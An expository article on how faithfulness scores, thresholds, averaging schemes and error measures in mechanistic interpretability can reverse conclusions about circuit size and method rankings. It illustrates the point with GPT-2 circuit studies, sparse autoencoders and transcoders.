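# How faithfulness thresholds shape conclusions in mechanistic interpretability

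## How an explanation of a model is tested

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to reverse engineer trained neural networks, describing the steps between input and output in a way a person can follow. Most of the work concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots, which read text and predict how it continues. A typical result is a statement such as "these 26 components work out which name comes next". Such statements can look convincing and still be wrong, so researchers test them. They rebuild a version of the model from the explanation alone, run it, and compare its output with the original's. This comparison gives a faithfulness score, and researchers accept the explanation if the score is good enough.

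Both the faithfulness score and what counts as "good enough" depend on test settings that the explanation doesn't specify, such as which outputs to compare and what to substitute for the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out. Changing one of these settings can turn a pass into a fail for the same explanation of the same model.

### The parts of a language model

A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information between tokens. For example, a head can copy a name from near the beginning of a sentence to its end. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token's vector separately, using many simple units called neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) stress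 in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that heads and MLPs always add their output to the existing vector. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's initial vector and every output added so far, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns this sum into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

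An activation is any number or vector that the model computes while processing a text. The model's weights stay the same from text to text. Since every component reads from the running sum, each component's output can reach every later component. One can therefore draw the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs and whose edges are the connections between them. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this literature studies, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

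### Circuits, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A circuit is a subset of the nodes and edges in that graph. Proposing a circuit means claiming that it carries out a given task and that the other components hardly matter for that task. A node can be as large as a whole MLP or as small as a single neuron, the unit Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) prefer in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

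A circuit made of heads locates a computation but leaves open what the activations passing between the heads mean. Looking at individual neurons often doesn't settle this, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a trained dictionary that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write the approximation of an activation x as

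x ≈ x₀ + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_M(x)·d_M

where x₀ is a constant vector, each d is the fixed direction of one feature, and each f(x) is how strongly that feature is active, never less than zero. There are far more features than x has entries, but training penalises activity, so on any one token nearly all the strengths are zero. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. An SAE with 16,000 features and an L0 of 50 describes each activation with about 50 of them, and the claim is that those 50 are what the activation contains.

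A transcoder is built much like an SAE, but it reads the input of an MLP and predicts that MLP's output, so it can replace the layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, describes this as a move from modelling representation to modelling computation, and thinks he and others underrated how large a move it was. An SAE's features are a valid account of what an activation contains if they are understandable and add up to that activation. Explaining a layer with a transcoder requires a riskier claim about how the layer computes its output from its input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extend the idea to a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing every MLP with the CLT gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention heads.

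### Keep the explanation, replace everything else

If an explanation contains everything in the model that matters for some behaviour, the model should still produce that behaviour when the information in its other parts is removed. To test this, the experimenter keeps the parts in the explanation, replaces the rest, runs the model and compares its outputs with those of the original model.

Ablation means replacing an activation with another value to remove its information. A replacement is needed because the layers after a head will add up whatever vector sits in its place. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of reference prompts, and resample ablation uses the component's value on some other prompt, usually one that differs from the original in a crucial detail. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness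 Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample ablation delete only what varies across the reference prompts and preserve what the prompts share, such as the grammar of a common template. The choice of ablation affects the score, and Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) warn in *CircuitKIT* that it can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

The most studied case is how GPT-2 small handles indirect object identification (IOI), the subject of *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The model is given an unfinished sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", and has to supply the next word. The correct answer is Mary, the name that occurs only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* measures performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. A difference of 0 means that the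 model assigns both names the same probability. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other (e to the power 3.56).

Wang and colleagues' explanation was a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some of these detect that John occurs twice, others steer attention away from John, and others copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also specifies the token positions at which each head matters, and includes 1.1% of all head-position pairs. To test it, they ran the model on IOI sentences and replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its mean. They computed the mean on sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names ("When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to"). A mean over the IOI sentences themselves would have preserved the information that a name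 repeats, since one repeats in all of them. They did not use zeros because later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. They did not replace any MLP outputs, so the test concerns heads only. With just the circuit intact, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, or 87% of the original.

SAEs are tested slightly differently. An SAE encodes the activation x at one place in the model, such as the output of the sixth MLP, into active features and decodes those into a reconstruction x̂. The experimenter then replaces x with x̂ and runs the remaining layers as usual. This removes the error term, x − x̂, which is the part of the activation that the features fail to capture. Because the test text has a next token at every point rather than a single right answer, Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure cross-entropy loss, the average negative log probability that the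 model gives to the token that actually comes next. They report the loss recovered, which is 0% for an SAE that outputs only zeros and 100% for a perfect reconstruction.

Dunefsky and colleagues test a transcoder in the same way, by swapping it for its MLP and recording how much the loss rises. Swapping all the MLPs at once is much harsher, because errors in early layers feed into later ones. When Ameisen and colleagues did this with their largest CLT for an 18-layer model, the replacement model's top choice for the next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. (They had kept only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, to leave out the boring ones.)

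### The normalised score

A logit difference of 3.10 is hard to read without knowing what the model would score with the relevant information gone. Much recent circuit work therefore uses a normalised score. Let Y be the logit difference. Y(clean) is its value for the full model on the original prompt, Y(circuit) its value when only the circuit is intact, and Y(corrupt) its value when nothing is intact. Then

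F = (Y(circuit) − Y(corrupt)) / (Y(clean) − Y(corrupt))

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) both use this form. They take Y(corrupt) from the "empty circuit", the model with every component ablated. Under resample ablation, this amounts to running the full model on the altered prompt.

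Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the full model puts Mary 4.0 ahead of John. On the prompt about Alice, Tom and Sarah, Mary's lead over John shrinks to 0.5, since neither name occurs in the text and Mary just happens to be the likelier word. With only the circuit intact, the lead is 3.3. Then F = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, and the circuit recovers 80% of the gap. (The 87% of Wang and colleagues skips the subtraction, which is the same as setting Y(corrupt) to zero.)

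F can be greater than 1 or less than 0. If the circuit's lead were 4.7, F would be 4.2 / 3.5 = 1.2. This can happen when the circuit leaves out components of the model that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has such components. Wang and colleagues found heads that lower the score of the name they attend to, and speculated that these heads hedge the model's predictions. Removing their direct influence raises the logit difference.

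Whether a faithfulness score (F) of 1.2 is better than 1.0 depends on what the circuit is for. Mueller and colleagues found that researchers were pursuing two different goals under one name, so they split the score into two measures. One rewards a high F, for researchers who want the components that help with a task. The other penalises any distance from 1, so that 1.2 is as bad as 0.8, for researchers who want the whole algorithm, including the parts that hurt performance.

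F falls below 0 when the circuit does worse than the empty circuit. If the circuit's lead in the example were −0.2, F would be −0.7 / 3.5 = −0.2. Rai and colleagues tested a circuit for addition in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on entity binding, where the model must recall which object was in which box in the prompt. The circuit scored −0.17.

### Properties that the score does not measure

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses "faithfulness" to mean how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and argues that this is a matter of degree. A faithfulness score measures only the match between outputs, so an explanation can score well and still fail in several other ways.

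A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. If a model has two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer, a circuit containing only one of them gets a perfect score but misses half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore call a circuit complete if removing the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model reduces performance equally, whichever set is removed. When they knocked out all the heads that copy the answer to the output, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They added the backups to the circuit, which then passed the test when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But a deliberate search found sets whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, almost the size of the entire effect. The circuit, which keeps 87% of the behaviour, is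 therefore incomplete by their own criterion. Arora and colleagues use the same name for a check that takes less computation, in which they ablate the circuit, keep everything else, and see whether F drops to 0.

A circuit can also include parts that don't matter. Minimality is the requirement that every part does. Every head in the IOI circuit met it, though some contributed as little as 1% of the original logit difference. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats minimality as the share of the model's edges that a circuit uses, and compares each circuit with 100 random edge sets of the same size. All 75 circuits in that study outperformed their random sets. This rules out that any edge set of that size would do, but it is an easy test to pass.

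Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement, because anyone able to judge would already understand the model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) give a reason to agree in the case of SAEs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and in many settings the automated interpretability and reconstruction scores were similar to those for trained models. Readable features and good reconstruction, even together, are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned to compute.

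An explanation is mechanistically faithful if it computes its output by the same steps as the model. This is probably what most readers think it means for a circuit or transcoder to "explain" a model. Olah compares the problem to sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same sorted list by different steps, so comparing only their outputs cannot distinguish them. Ameisen and colleagues look for differences by perturbing the original and the rebuilt model in the same way and checking whether both respond alike.

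Even a circuit made of the model's own components can mislead about mechanism, because a high score doesn't show whether the circuit contains one mechanism or two. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of addition and entity binding tasks. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on binding, at least as well as the circuits found for each task separately. But those separate circuits fail on each other's task (−0.17 and 0.12), and almost all of the mixed circuit's edges come from one or the other.

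### The form of a verdict

"This circuit explains the IOI task" is shorthand for a verdict with seven parts: the explanation itself, the rule for replacing the rest of the model, the measure, the baseline, the inputs, the averaging method and the threshold. The two tests described above specify these parts as follows.

| Part of the verdict | IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues | SAE, Rajamanoharan and colleagues |
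|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 26 heads at stated token positions | the SAE's features at one place in the model |
| Replacement rule | other heads take their mean over three-name prompts | the reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Measure | logit difference | cross-entropy loss |
| Baseline | a logit difference of zero | the model with zeros at that place |
| Inputs | sentences from 15 templates | an evaluation set of text |
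| Averaging | average over sentences, then compare | average the loss, then take the ratio |
| Threshold | no fixed cut-off | none; SAEs compete at equal L0 |

When a study sets a faithfulness threshold for a circuit, it is often 80%. Rai and colleagues describe the usual procedure as taking the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches this threshold.

Several rows involve more than one choice. Miller and colleagues break the replacement rule alone into six choices, including whether to ablate nodes or edges and whether to do so at every token or only at some. They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) adds the rule for extracting the circuit, including how it breaks ties between equally ranked parts.

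### Why size belongs next to the score

The whole model, taken as an explanation of itself, passes every faithfulness test. Nothing is replaced, so Y(circuit) equals Y(clean) and F = 1 under any settings. Miller and colleagues note that the full network is also trivially complete. Dictionaries have a similar trivial case. An SAE with two features for each entry of x, one for positive values and one for negative values, reconstructs x exactly but explains nothing. The problem shows up in its L0, the number of active features, which equals the number of nonzero entries in x.

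A faithfulness score should be reported with the size of the explanation. Mueller and colleagues compute faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and rate a method by the whole curve. Rajamanoharan and colleagues likewise plot loss recovered against L0, the average number of active features.

The measured size of a circuit also depends on the unit being counted. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that circuits for subject–verb agreement were about 100 times smaller when built from the neurons inside the MLPs than when built from the entries of the MLPs' output vectors. L0 is also an incomplete measure of size, because it counts the features active on a token but not the total number in the dictionary. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on their 18-layer model has an average L0 of 88 and a dictionary of 10 million features.

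## How a threshold turns a score into a verdict

Many methods for finding circuits don't return a single circuit. They return a list of the model's edges in order of estimated importance, and the researcher decides how far down the list to go. Let F(k) be the faithfulness score of the circuit made of the top k edges, with all other edges ablated. F is 0 for the empty circuit and 1 for the whole model, and it can dip or overshoot in between. A threshold t then picks out a size:

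k*(t) = the smallest k for which F(k) ≥ t

The claims "model A has the smaller circuit" and "method A finds smaller circuits" both compare two values of k* at one value of t.

Such a comparison holds at every threshold only if the two curves never cross. If A's curve lies above B's at every size, A reaches any given score at least as early as B, so A's circuit is never the larger one. If the curves do cross, some threshold favours each side. Take a size where A leads and set the threshold at A's score there: A passes at that size or sooner, and B needs more edges. Then do the same at a size where B leads. (This assumes curves that only rise. For a curve with dips, the condition applies to the best score reached so far, since k* depends only on when a curve first reaches the threshold.)

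### Two versions of GPT-2 small

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, gives an example of crossing curves. The study tested whether a model with simpler-looking activations also has smaller circuits. Elimadi further trained two copies of GPT-2 small on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training. In adversarial training, an attack repeatedly shifts the token vectors in whatever direction hurts the predictions most, and the model is trained to predict well despite these shifts. Both copies still solve more than 99% of IOI prompts. SAEs trained on the two models suggest that the adversarially trained one (the "robust" model) is simpler, with 1,196 features active at the relevant tokens against 1,612 in the standard model.

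To find the circuits, Elimadi ranked all 32,491 edges with EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). This method uses gradients to estimate how much the logit difference would change if an edge carried its value from another prompt. Elimadi then kept the top k edges and gave the rest their values from a prompt with the two names swapped. The larger circuits scored as follows:

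| Edges kept | F, standard model | F, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 32,491 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Reading off the first size that reaches each threshold gives the circuit sizes.

| Threshold | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
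| Standard model | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Robust model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

At a faithfulness threshold of 70%, the standard model has the smaller circuit. The two models tie at 80% and 85%, and the robust model's circuit is a quarter the size of the standard model's at 90% and an eighth the size at 95%. The threshold, which is the setting readers are least likely to look at, therefore determines whether the results support the claim that simpler activations mean a smaller circuit.

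The large ratios come from small differences in score. With 1,000 edges, the standard model's circuit scores 0.87 and the robust model's scores 0.91, so only the robust model's circuit meets the 90% threshold. The standard model's curve is nearly flat beyond that point, so its circuit needs another 3,000 edges to gain the missing 0.03. Where the curve is this flat, a slight change in the threshold or the score greatly changes the circuit size.

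Elimadi's grid of sizes is also coarse, with 16 sizes that are each about double the one before. A reported size of 1,000 therefore means only that the score reaches the threshold at more than 512 edges and at most 1,000. At 95%, the standard model's circuit could be about 4 to 16 times the size of the robust model's. At 80% and 85%, where the two models tie, their circuits could still differ in size by almost a factor of two. If one draws straight lines between the tested sizes, the two models' curves cross at about 880 edges and a score of 0.835, which would fall between the customary 80% threshold and 85%.

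The comparison also depends on using the first size that reaches the threshold. The robust model scores 0.97 with 2,000 edges but only 0.92 with 4,000. If a circuit has to reach 95% and stay there as edges are added, the robust model needs 8,000 edges, and its advantage shrinks from eightfold to twofold.

The adversarially trained models' advantage at high thresholds looks reliable. All four that passed Elimadi's checks needed at most 2,000 edges at both 90% and 95%, and another pair of models, trained on a different collection of web text, showed the same pattern. The standard model's lead at 70% is less certain, because in that pair the adversarially trained model needed 512 edges and the standard one needed 1,000. Elimadi ran each circuit search once, on one set of 200 prompts, so nobody knows how much these sizes vary by chance.

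Elimadi sets aside the 70% and 80% columns. He argues that below 85%, neither subgraph reproduces the behaviour well enough to count as a circuit, so their sizes can't be used to compare circuit size. The principle is reasonable, because a subgraph that loses 30% of the effect isn't much of an explanation. But the conclusion depends on this cutoff. The robust model never needs more edges than the standard one at the thresholds he keeps, but the ranking reverses when the lower thresholds are included. The cutoff would also disqualify circuits that other studies accept at 80%.

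### Loss budgets and ties

A threshold can also be a limit on loss. Yang Sheng and Jie Fu use one in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, where the task is to predict the next step of a short proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They generate the proofs from fixed rules. Some tasks need a single rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q, and others need several rules combined. The models are transformers with 416 million parameters.

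Sheng and Fu tested which of three starting points leads to larger circuits after the same reinforcement learning (training by reward) on combined tasks. One starting model had been trained on a curriculum leading from single-rule tasks to the full set, one only on single-rule tasks, and one only on combined tasks. For each model, they fitted a ranking of the components and took the smallest tested circuit whose loss stayed within a budget when everything else was ablated.

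With a budget of 0.04, the curriculum models have the largest circuits, followed by the single-rule models and then the combined-task models. With budgets of 0.08, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.20, the single-rule models have larger circuits than the curriculum models. The combined-task models have the smallest circuits at all five budgets, so only the comparison between the curriculum and single-rule models depends on the budget. The pattern is the same whether the extraction treats an attention head's query and key inputs, which determine where the head attends, as one node or two.

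Only 30% of the extractions met the budget of 0.04, compared with 63% at 0.08 and 76% at 0.20. When no tested circuit met the budget, the procedure fell back on the one with the lowest loss. Most of the circuit sizes at 0.04 therefore come from circuits that failed the test, and the fallback rule may partly explain the reversal.

Sheng and Fu also extracted what they call core circuits, selecting them mainly by how many proof steps the model still gets exactly right, with no loss budget. The curriculum models have the smallest core circuits of the three. Depending on the selection rule, they can therefore have the largest, middle-sized or smallest circuits.

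Their most striking result concerns a seemingly minor cut-off. To test whether two models use the same attention heads, they counted how many of the circuit's connections pass through each head, took the top ten heads in each model, and divided the number of heads in both sets by the number in either. With this cut-off, an ordinary model and one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero had an average overlap of 0.666, or about eight shared heads out of ten, which seems to indicate a shared mechanism.

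However, many of the 1,024 heads in each model have tied scores. The code broke ties by list order, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, leaving the circuits and scores unchanged, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about half a shared head on average. In a separate analysis that scored individual weights, there were no ties at the cut-off, and the overlap was 0.006, close to chance. These results do not support the claim that the models share heads.

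### Tolerances, targets and fixed sizes

The thresholds so far apply to a whole circuit: it passes if its score is high enough or its loss low enough. Other methods set a tolerance for each connection. The best known is ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), from Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC starts with the full model and works backwards from the output. At each edge it substitutes the value from an altered prompt and measures the KL divergence, which is how far the output probabilities have moved from the original model's. If removing the edge raises the divergence by less than a tolerance τ, the edge is gone for good:

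remove the edge if KL(without it) − KL(with it) < τ

The tolerance, τ, limits the damage from each removal but puts no useful limit on the total. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions by predicting the next argument's name. With τ = 0.095, ACDC kept 34 of the model's 1,377 edges. The 1,343 removals could in principle have added up to a divergence of almost 128, and the actual divergence was 1.2, which is still large. The average logit difference between the right name and wrong ones fell from 0.48 in the full model to −1.7 in the 34-edge circuit, so the circuit rates wrong names higher on average. With τ = 0.005, ACDC kept 258 edges, the divergence was 0.33, and the logit difference was 0.58, slightly better than the full model's.

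*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also uses ACDC but states the rule without the subtraction, so an edge is removed if the divergence afterward is below τ. Taken literally, this makes τ a limit on the whole circuit's error, so values of τ from the two papers aren't comparable.

A third option is to fix the circuit's size and measure its faithfulness. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* does this to compare methods. In models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits keep 79–99% of the original accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size keep 2–15%. EAP-IG does far worse, but the comparison uses sizes set by ACDC. In Elimadi's standard model, EAP-IG scores 0.13 with 128 edges and 0.87 with 1,000, so a method can do badly at one size and well at a larger one.

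On a plot of F(k), a target for the whole circuit is a horizontal line, a fixed size is a vertical line, and a tolerance per edge is roughly a limit on the slope. Elimadi's two curves show that this choice can also decide the winner:

- With a target of 95%, the robust model has the smaller circuit (2,000 edges against 16,000).
- With a fixed size of 512 edges, the standard model has the more faithful circuit (0.73 against 0.61).
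- Suppose one removes edges from the bottom of the list until the score starts to fall by more than 0.00005 per edge. Going from 2,000 edges to 1,000 costs the standard model 0.02, which is within the tolerance, and costs the robust model 0.06, which is not. The standard model ends up with 1,000 edges and the robust model with 2,000.

In the last case, the standard model wins under the rule because its extra edges contribute so little, even though its circuit stops at a score of 0.87 and the robust model's stops at 0.97.

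Thresholds vary widely, and so do the reasons for them. Khadka (2026) gives the most explicit argument in *MechRL*, which trains a policy to prune circuits by reinforcement learning. For every task, he first cuts GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges to the 3,000 that EAP-IG ranks highest. The best score possible within those 3,000 edges ranges from 0.85 for some versions of the Python task to 1.00 for choosing a pronoun, so he sets each task's target slightly below its best score.

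| Study | What the threshold limits | Values | Reason or role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conmy and colleagues | rise in KL divergence per edge | 0.0575 and 0.00398 for IOI; 0.5623 for repeated sequences | individual runs; methods compared over a sweep |
| *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | KL divergence when an edge is removed | one value per model | trades size against faithfulness |
| Elimadi | score of the whole circuit | 85%, with results from 70% to 95% | below 85% the behaviour is not reproduced well enough |
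| Khadka | score of the whole circuit | just below each task's ceiling | one shared target would be impossible for some tasks and trivial for others |
| Sheng and Fu | loss of the whole circuit | 0.12 or 0.15, depending on the experiment | main reporting points; sweep from 0.04 to 0.20 |

Conmy and colleagues probably chose their values of τ from a logarithmic scale, since 0.00398 is 10 to the power −2.4 and 0.5623 is 10 to the power −0.25. Which heads count as part of the IOI circuit depends on τ. At 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads, all of which belong to Wang and colleagues' circuit. At 0.00398, it kept 443 edges and included the heads that work against the right answer, along with a number of heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported.

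Sheng and Fu's loss budget follows earlier work, including the pruning step that OpenAI researchers used in 2025 on weight-sparse models, which are trained with most weights held at zero. Khadka's argument makes sense for training a policy, since a policy learns nothing from a target it can't reach. But it means that the threshold for "faithful" is lower for the Python task than for pronouns. None of the reasons in the table is based on what someone would use the circuit for.

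### Averaging over all sizes

Mueller and colleagues rate methods by the whole curve in MIB because they did not want a threshold to affect the comparison. Let k now be the share of the model's edges in the circuit, from 0 to 1. Their two measures are the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD):

CPR = ∫ F(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − F(k)| dk

CPR and CMD are averages over all circuit sizes, with higher CPR and lower CMD being better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) adopts both metrics, and Arora and colleagues use CMD to compare their method with earlier ones.

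An average over sizes has to give each size a weight, and here the weights are easy to miss. MIB joins its ten measured points with straight lines, so each point counts in proportion to the stretch of the axis around it:

| Share of edges | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.0075 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.075 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

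The four smallest sizes make up 1.4% of the score, and the three largest make up 85%. But researchers look for circuits at the small sizes. ACDC's circuit has 443 edges, or 1.3% of those in GPT-2 small, and both of Elimadi's models pass 85% at 1,000 edges, or 3%. A quarter of the weight goes to the complete model, for which F is always 1. On IOI in GPT-2 small, circuits built from random rankings recover essentially nothing until they include every edge, so they score 0.25 for CPR and 0.75 for CMD.

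Suppose one method finds nothing with fewer than 5% of the edges but finds a perfect circuit at every size from 5% up. Its CMD is 0.034. A second method finds a perfect circuit with 0.1% of the edges, but its scores dip to 0.9 at 20% and 50%. Its CMD is 0.06, so it ranks lower, even though its smallest perfect circuit is fifty times smaller. Anyone who wants a short explanation would prefer the second method.

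Elimadi's curves show the same thing with real data. He computed the area under F(k) on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling of the circuit counts equally, and got 0.87 for the standard model and 0.60 for the robust one (a perfect curve would score about 10.4). Averaging the same curves on a linear axis like MIB's gives 0.94 for the standard model and 0.96 for the robust one, which reverses their order. Circuits of up to 128 edges, most of which do worse than the empty circuit, take up 47% of the logarithmic axis but only 0.4% of the linear one. Elimadi uses the area to measure how well partial subgraphs recover the behaviour, not to judge circuit size, which seems right. The area also depends on how one builds circuits from the ranking. When he required every circuit to stay connected, the area for IOI rose by 0.81, three times the gap between the two models.

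CPR and CMD can also disagree with each other. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, NAP-IG, which ranks the entries of components' output vectors instead of edges, has the best CPR (1.87), but its CMD is 0.33, compared with 0.09 for the best method. A CPR of 1.87 means that its circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. The scores disagree partly because Mueller and colleagues build different circuits for the two metrics. For CPR they take the edges or nodes with the highest scores, and for CMD those with the largest effects in either direction.

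*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalizes methods for correctly identifying components that work against the right answer. Such a method ranks these components near the top, so they enter the circuit early, lower F and make CMD worse. The paper reports CMD only in an appendix. The objection is fair for small circuits, which may include the opposing components before the ones they oppose. It is weaker when the goal is to recover the model's whole algorithm, because a circuit that doesn't match the model's balance between the two kinds of component hasn't reproduced that algorithm at that size.

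If one method's faithfulness curve lies above another's at every circuit size, its CPR is higher under any weighting, and its circuit is never the larger of the two at any threshold. When the curves cross, the ranking depends on the weights, just as it would depend on a threshold, but the dependence is harder to see.

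## Measures of error: explained variance, loss, KL divergence and task scores

A faithfulness score, a loss budget and a tolerance on KL divergence all depend on a measure of error, and changing the measure alone can change the conclusion. With the same model, text and replaced parts, one explanation can score better than another on loss but worse on KL divergence. Some measures compare activations at the point where the explanation is inserted into the model, and others compare the model's final predictions.

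### Squared error and explained variance

The mean squared error (MSE) is the squared distance between an activation x and its reconstruction x̂, averaged over tokens. (For a transcoder, x is the MLP's output.) Activations are much larger in some layers and models than in others, so researchers often divide the error by the activations' variance. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), which applies transcoders to a chess model, defines

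explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a dictionary that always outputs x̄ scores 0. On any fixed set of activations the denominator is constant, so MSE and explained variance rank dictionaries in the same order.

The chess study also reports a relative error, the average length of x − x̂ divided by the average length of x. All its replacement layers have a relative error below 0.3 and an explained variance above 0.6. One layer could be near both limits, because the mean x̄ contributes to the length of x but not to its variance. Suppose that ‖x‖² averages 100, that x̄ accounts for 80 of this, and that the squared error averages 8. The relative error is then about √(8/100) = 0.28, and the explained variance is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. The term "explained variance" can also refer to different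 formulas. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) lists two versions among its metrics and marks one as an earlier, incorrect formula.

MSE and explained variance don't measure how the rest of the model uses the activation. For example, an activation might have only two directions. Values along the first have a variance of 99, and later layers never read them. Values along the second are +1 or −1, with a variance of 1, and determine which of two names the model predicts. The logit of Mary minus the logit of John is four times the value. A reconstruction that copies the first direction exactly and always outputs 0 along the second explains 99% of the variance. But the logit difference is now always 0, so the two names are equally likely and the loss rises from 0.018 to 0.693 nats. A reconstruction that keeps only the second direction explains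 1% of the variance and preserves the behaviour completely.

Real activations can be nearly this lopsided. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models in which a few entries of the activation are enormous at certain tokens. In the middle layers, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. Their SAEs for the model Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. If the dominant direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, then

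unexplained share outside the direction ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − w)

For Qwen, the two shares differ by a factor of about 890. The factor also depends on preprocessing. For one published GPT-2 dictionary, it is 10.9 on raw activations and 1.03 on the normalised activations the dictionary uses.

Unlike the first direction in the invented example, this one affects the model's computation, by marking tokens that attention heads attend to by default. Delisle and Tan therefore keep it exactly and train the SAE on what remains. This lowers both the total error and the error outside the dominant direction. They also tried whitening, which rescales the activations so that all directions vary about equally. Whitening cut the error outside the dominant direction by 39% but raised the total error to 2.4 times its previous value, so whether it improved the SAE depends on whether one counts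 the variance in the dominant direction.

### Loss, KL divergence and task scores

Let P(v) be the probability that the original model gives to token v, and Q(v) the probability with the explanation in place. If y is the token that actually comes next, then

change in loss = ln P(y) − ln Q(y)

KL(P‖Q) = the sum over all tokens v of P(v) · ln(P(v) / Q(v))

Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which P and Q have the same most likely token. Task scores compare a correct answer a with a chosen wrong answer b. The probability difference is Q(a) − Q(b), and the logit difference is ln(Q(a) / Q(b)).

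Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the original model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is the actual next token in the text. Explanation A swaps the probabilities of the other two tokens, and explanation B moves a little probability from the first token to the others.

| | Original | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.45, 0.33, 0.22 |
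| Change in loss | | 0 | 0.105 |
| KL divergence | | 0.041 | 0.005 |
| Most likely token | first | first | first |
| Logit difference, first minus second | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Logit difference, first minus third | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Probability difference, first minus second | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Probability difference, first minus third | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

A scores perfectly on loss and B does not, because loss depends only on the probability given to the token that came next. B is about eight times closer to the original model's output when measured by KL divergence. Top-1 agreement is the same for both.

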